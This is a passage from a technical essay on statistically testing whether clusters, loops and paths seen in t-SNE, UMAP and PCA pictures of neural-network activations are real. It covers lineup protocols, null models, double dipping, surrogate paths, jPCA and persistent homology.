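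Within three selected clusters, the perturbation score separated textures from photographs with an average AUC of 0.75. Kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA, reached 0.698, and a standard outlier detector reached 0.410. The lead over kernel PCA is small, and the outlier detector did worse than chance, which suggests that it was poorly suited to the task. An AUC of 0.75 also means that the score misses many misplaced textures or wrongly flags many photographs. The score also correlated with the classifier's uncertainty about each image, at 0.49 to 0.64 in the three clusters, which is better evidence that it tracks real ambiguity.

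The exact score took 35.2 seconds per point on a laptop, or about two days for 5,000 images. Using approximations and first selecting points at the edges of clusters cut the time per point to an average of 0.47 seconds. Singularity scores for all 5,000 points took 15.9 seconds. Liu and colleagues use the singularity scores to choose the perplexity, raising it until the largest scores stop falling steeply. Neither score covers every distortion, since Liu and colleagues name the starting positions and the optimisation itself as other causes. An entire cluster could be in the wrong place and still have low scores throughout, because each dot may be stable where it is.

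### scDEED

In *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, Liu and colleagues present a test for each point in an embedding. scDEED correlates the point's distances to its nearest neighbours in the data with the corresponding distances in the 2D embedding. It then computes a p-value by comparing this correlation with correlations from permuted data. It classes a point as dubious if its correlation is no better than chance.

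This flags points whose surroundings the method has scrambled, but it may not reveal a tear. Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 points from a rolled-up sheet, which t-SNE broke into two pieces at a perplexity of 150. Their perturbation score marked the points along the break, while scDEED classified most of the points as dubious. DynamicViz, which redraws the picture from resampled data and measures how much each point's surroundings vary, marked the break but also the two ends of the sheet.

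This comparison comes from a competitor, and it tests what the perturbation score was designed to do. The results for choosing a perplexity were mixed. On 421 mouse stem cells, one of scDEED's two rules chose a perplexity of 3, which produced false sub-clusters, while the singularity score chose 25. On another dataset, scDEED's rules chose 10 and 145, and the singularity score chose 95. The picture at 145 preserved neighbourhoods slightly better than the one at 95 (0.4223 against 0.4108 on Liu and colleagues' own measure).

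### Checking the neighbour graph before drawing it

When an expected cluster is missing, the neighbour graph may lack it, or the drawing may have lost it. Van der Hoorn and colleagues separate the two cases by scoring the graph itself, before t-SNE or UMAP places any dots. Their method needs labels for the expected clusters. A point's precision is the share of its link weight that goes to points with the same label:

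$$P_i=\frac{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{same label}}w_{ij}}{\sum_{j}w_{ij}}$$

Recall measures how well connected a class is in the graph. In the strict version, a point's recall is the share of the other points in its class that it links to directly. The lenient version also counts points it can reach through a chain of links within the class. A parameter $\alpha$ between 0 (lenient) and 1 (strict) mixes the two.

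For three clusters of 50 points, the t-SNE graph at a perplexity of 2 had perfect precision but very low recall of both kinds, which means it had already broken each cluster into pieces. At a perplexity of 5, precision and lenient recall were both 1. At 149, precision fell to 0.37 because most of the link weight ran between different clusters.

In a second case, they used UMAP to draw 19,029 nerve fibres from a brain, each labelled with one of eight bundles. In one picture, one bundle split another in two. Lenient recall for the split bundle was high, so its points were connected in the graph and the split was an artefact of the drawing. A second run with the same settings left the bundle whole. With 735 recordings of people performing six activities, the fault was in the graph. Precision showed that the graph mixed several of the activities, so no drawing of it could be expected to show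 six clusters.

A single link can change lenient recall drastically. Suppose a class of 1,000 activations falls into two unconnected halves of equal size, and each point has 15 links within its half. Each point's recall is then $15/(15+500)\approx3\%$. Adding one link between the halves, perhaps from an odd activation, raises recall to 100% for every point with no link to the other half, even though UMAP might still draw the halves far apart.

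Precision also needs a baseline, because it will be about 0.5 if two classes are equally common and the labels are unrelated to the activations. For t-SNE, each measure has the same value for a dataset and its impostor, because their affinities are the same.

Van der Hoorn and colleagues also chose the perplexity using a score that combines precision and recall, and got 606 for the nerve fibres. This is reasonable when the labels are well established and the aim is to display them. But if the question is whether a network's activations fall into the labelled groups at all, choosing the perplexity whose embedding best matches the labels biases the answer towards yes.

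## How can an apparent cluster be tested against chance?

Scores such as the share of neighbours preserved compare a picture with its data. They don't show whether chance alone would produce a similar group of dots, and people are bad at judging this by eye.

### What viewers see

The clustering illusion is the tendency to see real groups in randomly scattered points. It arises easily with scatter plots because people group things by position. De Bodt and colleagues point to two Gestalt principles of perception: objects placed near one another look similar, and objects in separate areas look distinct. Groups separated by white space in a t-SNE or UMAP picture therefore look different in kind, although readers can infer little about the data from the width of the gap.

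*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies that found that clear separation between clusters is a key factor in which projections people prefer. A researcher who tries several perplexities and keeps the best-looking picture will therefore tend to keep the one with the widest gaps.

Experience is only a limited help in judging projections. *DumbleDR* (2021) describes an experiment in which Lewis and van der Maaten showed nine uncoloured projections to people who knew little about the original data, and asked them to pick two good ones and a bad one. Their choices varied widely. Experts agreed with one another more than novices did, but this may only reflect shared taste.

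### How researchers use the pictures

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) reviews 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. In 65% of them, researchers compared clusters in the picture. Many used the picture as an informal statistical test, concluding that the measurements could distinguish known groups if those groups looked separate. Some also interpreted between-cluster distances that the method does not preserve. Most did not say whether they had changed settings such as perplexity.

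Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the field that builds interactive tools for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Of the 12 practitioners they interviewed, five said it was hard to choose a final picture because the result changed so much with the settings. Three said they used UMAP because they feared reviewers would criticise anything less familiar.

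The review considers it misuse to apply a method that does not preserve the property the researcher wants to read from the picture. By this standard, t-SNE and UMAP are unsuitable for judging how far apart clusters are, how dense they are, or how well labelled classes separate. Class separation matters most for neural networks, because researchers often colour activations by class to show that a model distinguishes the classes.

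Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding clusters and outliers, which seems too generous. They rely partly on a user study in which people identified clusters best with these two methods. But success on data with known clusters doesn't show how often people would see clusters in data that has none, and t-SNE can draw clumps from a single Gaussian. Bergam and colleagues' experiments with fraudulent transactions are also evidence against using t-SNE to find outliers.

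### Hiding the real picture among false ones

Buja and colleagues proposed the lineup protocol in 2009 as a way to test a viewer's impression of a picture. The researcher makes 19 datasets from a null model, draws each by the same method as the real data, and places the real picture at random among them. A viewer who has not seen the real picture then picks the one that looks most different.

If the real data came from the null model, a viewer would pick the real picture with probability $1/20=0.05$. For $K$ viewers who choose independently among $m$ pictures, the probability that at least $x$ of them pick the real one is

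$$P(X\ge x)=\sum_{i=x}^{K}\binom{K}{i}\left(\frac1m\right)^{i}\left(1-\frac1m\right)^{K-i}$$

Cook (2015) shows in *Data Visualization*, a set of lecture slides, that if five viewers each pick one of 20 pictures at random, the chance that three or more choose the picture of the real data is 0.0012.

This figure depends heavily on the viewers judging independently. If all five see the same 20 pictures and have the same sense of what looks odd, they will all pick the same picture, which will be the real one by chance 5% of the time. Their agreement is then no stronger evidence than one viewer's choice. Giving each viewer a fresh set of 19 null pictures barely helps. If the viewers judge alike, three or more of the five will still pick the real picture about 4% of the time, because they all see the same real dataset, which may be unusual by chance. Adding null pictures helps more than adding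 viewers.

In Buja and colleagues' second procedure, which Cook calls the Rorschach protocol after the inkblot test, viewers see only null pictures, so that they learn how much apparent structure chance can produce before they look at real data. This would be useful for anyone who reads t-SNE pictures, since the clumps t-SNE produces from noise at a low perplexity can look convincing to someone who has never seen them.

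Each null dataset must go through every step that the real activations did. If the researcher reduced the activations to 50 components, tried ten perplexities and kept the picture with the clearest clusters, each null dataset needs the same reduction and the same ten tries. If the researcher also tested several layers and reported the best one, that search must be repeated too. When 32 layers have no real clusters and their test results are independent, there is an 81% chance that at least one layer will pass a 5% test. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but it is still far above 5%.

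*EVM* (2023) notes that lineups have matched or beaten conventional tests in some settings, but that good null pictures are hard to make and impartial viewers are impractical to find. *Explorations of the lineup protocol for visual inference* (Roy Chowdhury, 2014) points out that the particular null pictures drawn can make the real one easier or harder to spot.

In large samples, a lineup has an advantage over a numerical test because a viewer can only pick out a difference large enough to see. Cook describes data on almost half a million flights at Seattle's airport, where nearly every difference in efficiency between wind directions was statistically significant, mainly because there were so many flights. But t-SNE removes much of this advantage, because it can make a tiny, consistent difference as visible as a large one. A successful lineup of t-SNE pictures therefore shows that the data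 differ from the null model, but not by how much.

### Projections that use the labels

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP don't normally use class labels, but other projections do, and these can separate classes even when the labels are unrelated to the data. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, finds directions that spread the classes apart while keeping each class narrow.

To see how far this can go, take $n$ activations $x_i$ in $d$ dimensions and give each a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ by tossing a coin. We look for a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ with

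$$w\cdot x_i+b=y_i\qquad\text{for every } i$$

This is a set of $n$ linear equations with $d+1$ unknowns. If $n$ is at most $d+1$ and the points are in general position (here, none lies in the flat space spanned by the others), the equations always have a solution. That solution projects every point labelled $+1$ onto one spot and every point labelled $-1$ onto another. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a researcher can therefore separate up to 4,097 activations perfectly by any labels. Even with 8,194 points, a linear boundary can separate half of all possible labellings, by a theorem of Cover.

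A less flexible projection has the same problem. Researchers often average the activations of each class and project all the activations onto the line through the two averages. If the activations are pure noise with variance 1 in each of $d$ dimensions, and each class has $m$ of them, the averages lie about $\sqrt{2d/m}$ apart, while each class has a standard deviation of 1 along the line.

| Activations per class, in 4,096 dimensions | Gap between classes in pure noise, in standard deviations |
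|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 |

With 100 activations per class, the picture shows two clouds far apart, even though the labels are random. The gap is smaller if a few directions account for most of the variance, as they do in many models.

In 2010, Toth and colleagues published such a separation in a study of gene activity in the brains of paper wasps. Cook's version of the example has four groups of 12 wasps (foundresses, gynes, queens and workers) and 40 randomly selected gene measurements. Linear discriminant analysis separated the groups. In *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations* (2015), Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues, including Toth, examined the case with lineups and concluded that the published separation was an error. In Cook's summary, the wasp data looked no different from data with randomly assigned labels.

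The theorem nearly applies here, but not strictly, because 40 dimensions can always separate 41 points and there are slightly more wasps than that. Subtracting the four group averages leaves only 44 independent differences between wasps, spread over 40 dimensions. By the Marchenko-Pastur law, the variance within groups then appears to be only about 0.2% of its true value in the direction where it looks smallest. Linear discriminant analysis favours such directions because the groups look narrow there.

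More dimensions can also hide a real difference. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues added up the absolute differences between the averages of two groups of 15 points over all $p$ dimensions. In pure noise, each dimension contributes about 0.29 on average. They gave a single dimension a real gap of six standard deviations, which raises the total by about 5.7 however many dimensions there are. With 4,096 dimensions, noise alone contributes about 1,193, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the increase from the real gap is smaller than the random variation.

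The remedy is to fit the projection on some activations and plot others. In the example with 100 activations per class, the gap of nine standard deviations would shrink to about zero for new activations, while a real difference would remain. Near-duplicate prompts must go on the same side of the split, or some plotted activations will be near-copies of those used to fit the projection. Even then, a gap that remains could come from differences in wording between the classes.

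Cashman and colleagues describe a chemistry study of 42 turmeric samples in which PCA did not clearly distinguish three species. The chemists then applied partial least squares discriminant analysis, which uses the species labels, and reported three separate groups. This separation means little unless it also holds for samples left out of the fit.

### Tests in the full space

Researchers can also test for clusters without plotting the data. In one simple test, the researcher divides the activations into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves the centres to make the clusters tight. The researcher computes the silhouette score in the original space, then samples perhaps 1,000 artificial datasets from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance matrix as the activations, and clusters and scores each one in the same way.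 The p-value is roughly the share of artificial datasets that score at least as high as the real one.

The comparison is needed because k-means can split any data into two clusters. If it cuts a single one-dimensional bell curve in half, the two halves have an average silhouette score of about 0.55, which is higher than the 0.5 of the two genuine clusters in the earlier example, whose squared distances were 1 and 4. Activations with one very large dimension behave much like a single bell curve, so a silhouette score of 0.5 may not be evidence of separate groups.

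With fewer activations than dimensions, this null model is difficult to build, because the sample covariance matrix exaggerates the largest variances and sets many others to zero. SigClust, a test designed for such data, addresses the problem by estimating a background level of noise and raising the smaller eigenvalues to that level. Its null hypothesis is still a single Gaussian. Its statistic is the share of the total variance left within the clusters after k-means has split the data in two, so a low value suggests clusters. For a large sample from one Gaussian with eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, the expected value is

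$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

If the first component explains 10% of the variance, that is 0.94. If it explains nearly all of it, the value is 0.36.

The gap statistic uses a different null model, points spread evenly through a box, usually aligned with the principal components and as wide as the data in each direction. Let $W_k$ be the sum of squared distances from each point to its cluster's centre when there are $k$ clusters. Then

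$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{box}}[\log W_k]-\log W_k$$

The usual rule for the gap statistic chooses the smallest number of clusters $k$ whose gap is at least the gap for $k+1$ minus an allowance for simulation error. Unlike the silhouette score, which needs at least two clusters, the gap statistic can indicate that there is only one.

The dip test applies to a single list of numbers, such as the positions of activations along a line. It measures the largest difference between their cumulative distribution and that of the closest single-peaked distribution, then checks whether numbers drawn at random from a uniform distribution would often differ by as much. Two equally large Gaussian groups have two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, so the test misses groups that overlap more than this. The researcher must also choose the line using separate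 data, because a line fitted to labels or clusters can produce two peaks from noise.

Split-half stability measures how consistently the clusters recur. The researcher divides the activations at random, clusters each half, and uses each set of centres to assign the same points to clusters. The two assignments should mostly agree if the clusters are real, but they can also agree when there are no clusters. For example, when k-means splits a long Gaussian cloud in two, it cuts across the long axis every time. With 1,000 points in each half and nearly all the variance along that axis, the two cuts agree on about 98% of points. The researcher therefore needs to compare the stability score against the same null model used for the silhouette score.

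### The null model decides the question

Rejecting a null model shows only that the data differ from it. Rejecting a single Gaussian doesn't establish two clusters, since most shapes are not Gaussian. The next table gives the share of variance left after the best split into two clusters, for large samples of four simple shapes. SigClust reports a significant result when the share for the data is clearly below the Gaussian's, and the gap statistic selects two clusters over one when the share is clearly below the box's.

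| Data | Share left | Gaussian with the same covariance | Evenly filled box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bell curve on a line | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Points spread evenly along a line | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Points spread evenly around a ring | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Two bell curves four standard deviations apart | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Only the last row contains two groups. SigClust also rejects its null model for the evenly filled line, which has no gap. For the ring, both tests favour two clusters. The dip test also fails on the ring, because the ring's points pile up at the two ends when we project them onto a line. So if a network represents the months of the year as an even circle, all three tests can report clusters.

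The gap statistic is more prone to the opposite mistake, missing clusters that exist. For data drawn from two equal bell curves on a line, it selects two clusters only when the centres are at least about three standard deviations apart, although the combined distribution has two peaks once they are more than two standard deviations apart.

The right null model for testing whether known labels are related to the activations shuffles the labels and leaves the activations unchanged. This preserves every ring, gap and large dimension, so none of them can produce a false result. However, a significant result doesn't show that the activations form clusters. Short and long texts could differ significantly in a layer that represents length as a smooth scale with no clusters.

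The tests also differ in whether they show how large the difference between clusters is. In the earlier example, noise in 4,096 dimensions reduced a silhouette score from 0.5 to about 0.06. The two centres remain about 1.7 apart, while the noise along the line between them has a standard deviation of only 0.05. If the clusters' own spread lies mostly in other directions, a dip test along that line will easily detect two peaks. Both results are needed to show that the groups are distinct and that the difference between them is a small part of the layer's variation.

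### Testing a cluster on the data that suggested it

Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a single bell curve, cuts them at the mean and runs a t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages. The two halves differ by 1.6, and each has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the t statistic is

$$\frac{1.6}{0.6\times\sqrt{1/50+1/50}}\approx13$$

The p-value is below $10^{-20}$ even though there is only one group. The t-test assumes that the groups were fixed before anyone saw the data, but here the groups were formed from the same data being tested, which statisticians call double dipping.

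The same thing happens when a researcher selects a cluster in a UMAP picture and tests whether its activations differ from the rest. They almost certainly will, because UMAP placed them together for being similar. Cashman and colleagues found several papers that ran tests such as the t-test on PCA's output, and they object to this in general as double dipping. Their objection is a little too broad, because a test that shuffles the labels keeps its stated error rate if the labels existed beforehand, PCA did not use them, and the researcher chose the component in advance. Such a test may still miss a difference that PCA discarded.

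Repeating the test on new inputs does not fix the problem if the researcher sorts them by the old clusters. Assigning 100 new numbers to the nearer of the two old centres cuts the new bell curve in half again, and again gives a t statistic of about 13. The researcher can instead define the group by something other than the activations, such as "prompts that mention a court", and check whether new prompts of that kind lie together. Another option is to test for a gap between the groups instead of a difference in their averages. The researcher fixes the line between the two centres using the old activations, then runs a dip test on the new activations along that line. Biostatisticians have also developed tests that correct for the clustering step.

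### Clustering UMAP's output

Some researchers use UMAP to reduce data to between five and ten dimensions and then cluster the result. BERTopic, a popular program for finding topics in texts, does this with five dimensions by default. De Bodt and colleagues list preprocessing as a typical use of UMAP and give two to ten as its usual number of dimensions.

There are good reasons to run a clustering algorithm on UMAP's output. Many clustering algorithms look for dense regions separated by sparse ones, which are hard to find when nearly all distances are alike. UMAP's affinities restore the contrast between near and far points. UMAP's documentation shows that this can help a density-based algorithm recover the ten MNIST digits far better than it does from a PCA reduction. Using more than two dimensions also leaves the points less crowded than in a flat picture.

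But the extra dimensions do not change the neighbour graph or remove any distorted links in it, and UMAP still pulls linked points tightly together. A high silhouette score in UMAP's coordinates is therefore not evidence of a large gap in the activations.

The reported successes come mostly from data with known classes, such as digits. They show that a method can find known groups, but not how often it reports clusters in data that has none. Without that error rate, the number of clusters it finds in a new set of activations is hard to interpret. A researcher can estimate the rate for a particular case by running null datasets through the whole procedure with the same settings and counting the clusters it reports.

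Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, cluster the activations or other data in the original space before drawing them, rather than after. They draw each cluster separately, for example with PCA, then move, turn or reflect the drawings as rigid pieces so that the distances between points in different clusters match the original distances as closely as possible. To prevent overlap, they multiply the distances between clusters by a single number, $\alpha$.

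They tried this on 5,000 points from ten Gaussian clusters in ten dimensions, with all the centres equally far apart. At $\alpha=1$, the drawings of the clusters overlapped because they formed a ring with room for only about four. At $\alpha=2$, the drawings barely touched, and the picture looked much like t-SNE's. Unlike t-SNE, which clusters the points and widens the gaps in a single step, this method lets a reader know which algorithm made the clusters and how much the gaps have grown.

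Coda and colleagues rightly present this as a gain in transparency, but it doesn't protect against false clusters, because the picture shows whatever the clustering algorithm returns. If k-means splits a single Gaussian cloud in two and $\alpha$ is large enough, the picture shows two separate islands. The clusters still have to pass a test in the original space before anyone draws them.

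## How can an apparent loop, path or low-dimensional surface be tested?

The cluster tests ignore the order of the points, but a path depends on that order. Almost any path looks far from random when compared with a null model that destroys it. Researchers can instead build surrogate paths, which keep chosen features of the real path and randomise the rest, and run the same PCA on them.

### Surrogate paths

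The simplest surrogate is the matched random walk from the earlier comparisons, which keeps the length of each step but gives it a random direction. The researcher runs PCA on each of, say, 999 surrogates and records the share of variance explained by the first two components. If $b$ surrogates match or exceed the real path's share, the p-value is $(b+1)/1000$. To test a claim about shape, the researcher instead compares a measure of that shape, chosen in advance, such as the position of a turning point or the distance from start to end.

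Other surrogates keep more of the real path, so rejecting them shows something more specific.

| Surrogate | What it keeps | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The length of each step | The directions of the steps are related |
| Random signs (each step reversed with probability ½) | The length and axis of each step | Steps tend to reinforce or cancel one another |
| Shuffled order | Every step, and so both ends of the path | The order of the steps matters |
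| Randomised phases | The smoothness of each dimension | The dimensions change together |

The hypothesis that a path's steps point in random directions is easy to reject. In 4,096 dimensions, if such steps have equal lengths, the squared distance from start to end differs from the sum of the squared step lengths by only about 2%. Even a slight tendency for the real steps to point the same way will therefore be significant, so the size of the difference matters more than the p-value. Real updates may also lie in only a small part of the space, which is enough to reject random directions but not random signs.

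A path of ten unit steps east followed by ten north shows what shuffling the order of the steps adds. Every reordering stays in the same plane, so two components always explain 100% of the variance and the turn can't be detected from the spectrum. It can be detected from how far the path strays from the straight line between its ends. The real path's corner lies 7.1 units from that line, while a shuffled path usually strays by only 2 or 3. Of the 184,756 possible orders, only two, including the real one, stray as far as 7.1 units.

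Phase randomisation splits each dimension's values into waves of different frequencies, then shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its strength. If all dimensions receive the same shifts, the covariance matrix and variance spectrum stay the same, so only the shape can be tested. The method also treats the end of the path as joined to the start, so it is a poor choice for a path that ends far from where it began.

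When a picture pools many prompts, their surrogates should be randomized together, because all prompts pass through the same weights. The researcher can draw one random rotation for each layer and apply it to every prompt's update at that layer. This keeps the similarity between prompts and destroys only the relation between layers.

### Rotations in the motor cortex

Neuroscientists have argued over a similar problem for more than a decade. In 2012, Churchland and colleagues reported that activity in the motor cortex, a brain area that controls movement, rotates when a monkey reaches for something. They reduced the activity to six principal components, $X$, and fitted

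$$\dot X = MX, \qquad M^\top=-M$$

Such a matrix makes the rate of change $\dot X$ perpendicular to $X$, so $X$ turns around the origin. Their method, jPCA, then plots the plane in which the rotation is strongest. The curves turned in the same direction for different reaches. Churchland and colleagues took this as evidence that the motor cortex works as a dynamical system, in which the present state drives the next, rather than encoding features of the movement.

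Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalysed the data, which covered 218 neurons and 108 types of reach. They sorted the neurons by when their activity peaked and found that the order stayed roughly the same across reaches. They then averaged the activity of the early, middle and late neurons separately and plotted the three averages against one another, which gave similar curves without PCA or jPCA.

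In one simulation, each of 218 artificial neurons had a single bell-shaped response, which came slightly later than the previous neuron's and had a random height for each reach. Nothing else about the simulation resembled the motor cortex. jPCA produced circles as long as the wave of activity started at different times for different reaches. The circles disappeared when all the neurons peaked together. Small delays also produced the loop in the earlier example of neurons that share one signal.

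Lebedev and colleagues also used linear regression to turn the recordings into a circle and a figure of eight. Both fits worked on reaches left out of the fitting, so success on held-out data is weak evidence of a real pattern when the held-out paths closely resemble the fitted ones.

One control by Lebedev and colleagues is harder to interpret. They shuffled the reaches separately for each neuron, which preserved the firing order. PCA still gave curved paths, but jPCA returned noise. They attribute the noise to a step in jPCA that subtracts each neuron's average over all reaches, which they say makes the shuffled data unsuitable for the method. But Churchland and colleagues included that step to remove rotations common to every reach, and the shuffle leaves little else, so noise is arguably the correct result. The circles returned when Lebedev and colleagues delayed half of the reaches by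 100 milliseconds. This supports their case, because it shows that a shared sequence with different starting times is enough to produce circles.

Elsayed and Cunningham proposed a stricter control in 2017. As *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains, it tests whether a pattern follows from simpler features of the data, namely the means and correlations across times, neurons and conditions. Let $Z_{tkc}$ be the activity of neuron $k$ at time $t$ in condition $c$, after subtracting the means. The covariance between times $i$ and $j$ is

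$$\Sigma^T_{ij}=\sum_{k}\sum_{c}Z_{ikc}\,Z_{jkc}$$

and the covariances between neurons and between conditions have the same form. The method draws surrogates from the most random distribution whose expected covariances match these. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* uses three versions, which match the covariances across time alone, across time and neurons, or across all three. Comparing the versions shows which simpler feature, if any, accounts for the pattern.

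*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* applied jPCA to 1,000 such surrogates, and the rotations in the recorded neurons were significant. They were no longer significant when the study kept only as many neurons as it had muscle or movement signals. A test may therefore fail to reject the null model only because there were too few signals.

Passing this test does not answer Lebedev and colleagues' objection. The surrogates preserve how activity covaries across neurons and across times, but not which neuron is active when, so data with only a fixed firing order could also pass. Lebedev and colleagues point out that jPCA would find rotations even in neurons pooled from different monkeys, although those neurons don't form one dynamical system.

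Artificial networks produce the same pattern. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* found strong rotations in a trained recurrent network, which processes its input step by step, and interpreted them as a by-product of units becoming active one after another.

### A helix in a network trained on atomic nuclei

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. Each number has its own learned token embedding. In PCA pictures, the embeddings run in numerical order along a helix, and even numbers lie apart from odd ones.

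Kitouni and colleagues knew that PCA can produce phantom oscillations and gave two reasons to think that theirs were real. One was that the network still predicted binding energy (the energy needed to break a nucleus apart) fairly well when they set all but the first few principal components to zero and passed the result through the rest of the network. This shows that the network uses those components, but not that the oscillations matter. The first component of any smooth, ordered set already places the numbers in order, and binding energy rises almost in proportion to the number of particles in the nucleus, so that component alone could account for much of the accuracy.

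Their second argument is that their components show richer patterns than phantom oscillations, in which each component has its own frequency and slower waves explain more variance. This is convincing for the split between even and odd numbers, which smoothness can't explain because neighbouring numbers are on opposite sides. In a random walk with 118 points, one for each proton number, a component that alternates at every step would explain about 0.01% of the variance, but in the proton embeddings the split appears on the third component.

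The evidence for the helix is weaker. The first three components of a random walk follow $\cos\theta$, $\tfrac12\cos2\theta$ and $\tfrac13\cos3\theta$ as $\theta$ goes from 0 to $\pi$. Over the middle two-thirds of the walk, the second and third components go once around a closed loop while the first moves steadily in one direction, which makes one turn of a distorted helix in three dimensions. Kitouni and colleagues fitted their helix to the part of the picture that looked most like one. That part made about one turn, since the helix went around twice when they doubled its frequency. Smoothness alone would be much less likely to produce several turns at a constant frequency with similar variance on two components. Surrogates with the embeddings' own step lengths would have tested whether smoothness alone could explain the helix, but they compared the patterns with noise only in general terms.

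Their training experiments and changes to the embeddings are better evidence. The helix appeared only when binding energy was among the training targets, although other targets also put the numbers partly in order. Lengthening the helix by 20% shifted the predictions by a roughly constant amount. Changing its radius by 50% sharpened or flattened the arcs in the predicted energy. The paper links these arcs to a term in the standard formula that lowers the binding energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ. The helix's bends therefore affect the output in a way that makes physical sense.

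However, a network trained without weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) predicted about as well using a continuous curve that was not a helix. Training with weight decay favours the helix as a way to represent the data, but nuclear physics does not require it.

### Turning points in training

PCA pictures of a language model at successive points in training often contain arches, and some researchers read the turning points as boundaries between stages of learning. Critics object that a random walk produces the same Lissajous curves, with turning points that mean nothing. A researcher who studies these stages replied in an online discussion that the turning points can still be informative. If training happens in stages, the first component tends to measure progress through them, and the second tends to turn halfway through that progress, which may be far from halfway through the training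 time. The researcher had seen this in a few systems but had only part of a proof, and advised caution.

If a network moves in one direction for the first 30% of training and then at right angles to it, the second principal component turns exactly at 30%. For a random walk with equal steps, it turns at 50%, so the position of the turn would reveal the change in direction.

But a random walk can also turn early. If its steps are three times as long in the first half as in the second, the formula for the components puts the turn at one-third of the run. Training often changes a network fastest near the start, so an early turn may reflect only the speed of change. The run should therefore be compared with surrogates that have the same step lengths. If it turns at a point well away from where the surrogates turn, that is evidence that the direction of training changed.

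Even then, the change in direction may not mark a stage of learning. Showing that it does requires a measure of the network's behaviour that doesn't depend on PCA, such as the loss on unusual inputs used in the earlier study of small regression transformers. Such a measure can also provide evidence of a real stage when the path happens to turn at the same point as the surrogates.

### Finding loops with persistent homology

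A loop in a picture may be an open path that crosses itself or nearly closes in projection. Persistent homology looks for loops in the original distances:

1. Choose a distance $\tau$ and link every pair of points that lie within $\tau$ of each other.
2. Fill in every triangle whose three sides are all links.
3. Increase $\tau$ from zero. Record the value at which each loop appears, called its birth, and the value at which triangles have filled it, called its death.
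4. Subtract the birth from the death to get the loop's persistence. Long-lived loops are more likely to reflect the shape of the data than gaps between sampled points.

In the earlier example of the twelve months, neighbouring months have activations 1 unit apart and all other pairs are $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart. At $\tau=1$, twelve links form a ring. At $\tau=1.41$, every pair is linked and triangles fill the ring, so its persistence is 0.41. Without the similarity between December and January, the links at $\tau=1$ form an open chain. All the remaining links and triangles appear together at $\tau=1.41$, so no loop ever forms. PCA draws both versions almost as circles, but persistent homology detects a loop only in the first.

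Noise in many dimensions can hide the loop. In the earlier example of two clusters, noise added about 20.5 to every squared distance, give or take half a unit. With the same noise, the ring is born at about $\sqrt{21.5}\approx4.64$ and dies at about $\sqrt{22.5}\approx4.74$. The noise also varies enough for some links across the ring to appear before the ring is complete.

Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, tested how noise affects the detection of a loop as the number of dimensions grows. They sampled 1,000 points from a circle of radius 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. Persistent homology with Euclidean distances found no loop when the data had more than about 30 dimensions. t-SNE and UMAP, which rely on nearest neighbours, still showed the loop when the data had 50 dimensions.

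The remedy is to replace the Euclidean distances with distances computed on the neighbour graph. One of these, effective resistance, imagines a walker who moves along randomly chosen links. Let $H_{ij}$ be the average number of steps needed to get from point $i$ to point $j$, $k_i$ the number of links at point $i$, and $V$ the sum of all the $k_i$. With $a_{ij}=1$ for linked points and 0 otherwise, the distance is

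$$R_{ij}=\frac{H_{ij}+H_{ji}}{V}-\frac1{k_i}-\frac1{k_j}+\frac{2a_{ij}}{k_ik_j}$$

The first term alone fails in large graphs because it depends almost entirely on how many links the two points have, and the other terms correct for this. Damrich and colleagues also recommend diffusion distance, which compares where random walkers that start at the two points are likely to be after a fixed number of steps. Both measures are called spectral distances because they can be computed from eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph.

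Spectral distances work better than shortest-path distances because they depend on all the links in the graph. One mistaken link across a ring creates a shortcut that changes many shortest paths, but it has little effect on spectral distances because a random walk seldom crosses it.

To score the result, Damrich and colleagues compared the persistence of the last expected loop, $p_m$, with that of the next one:

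$$s_m=\frac{p_m-p_{m+1}}{p_m}$$

A score near 1 means that exactly the expected $m$ loops stand out. On six datasets of single-cell gene activity with known cycles, spectral distances scored higher than the other methods. The malaria data should contain two loops, one for the parasite's reproduction in blood cells and one for its transmission between humans and mosquitoes. Both spectral distances detected them with scores above 0.9, while the ordinary distance for those data missed them. Running persistent homology on 2D t-SNE and UMAP embeddings gave worse results on average than spectral distances but better results than ordinary persistent homology, which supports using the pictures to notice loops.

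The scores are probably optimistic for new data, because Damrich and colleagues knew how many loops to expect and reported the best setting for each method on each dataset. They also found persistent loops that were probably wrong, and they have no proof that spectral distances overcome the noise. Diffusion distance did poorly on a sparsely sampled torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). The amount of computation needed to find loops can grow as the sixth power of the number of points, so they reduced datasets of more than 4,000 cells to 1,000 cells.

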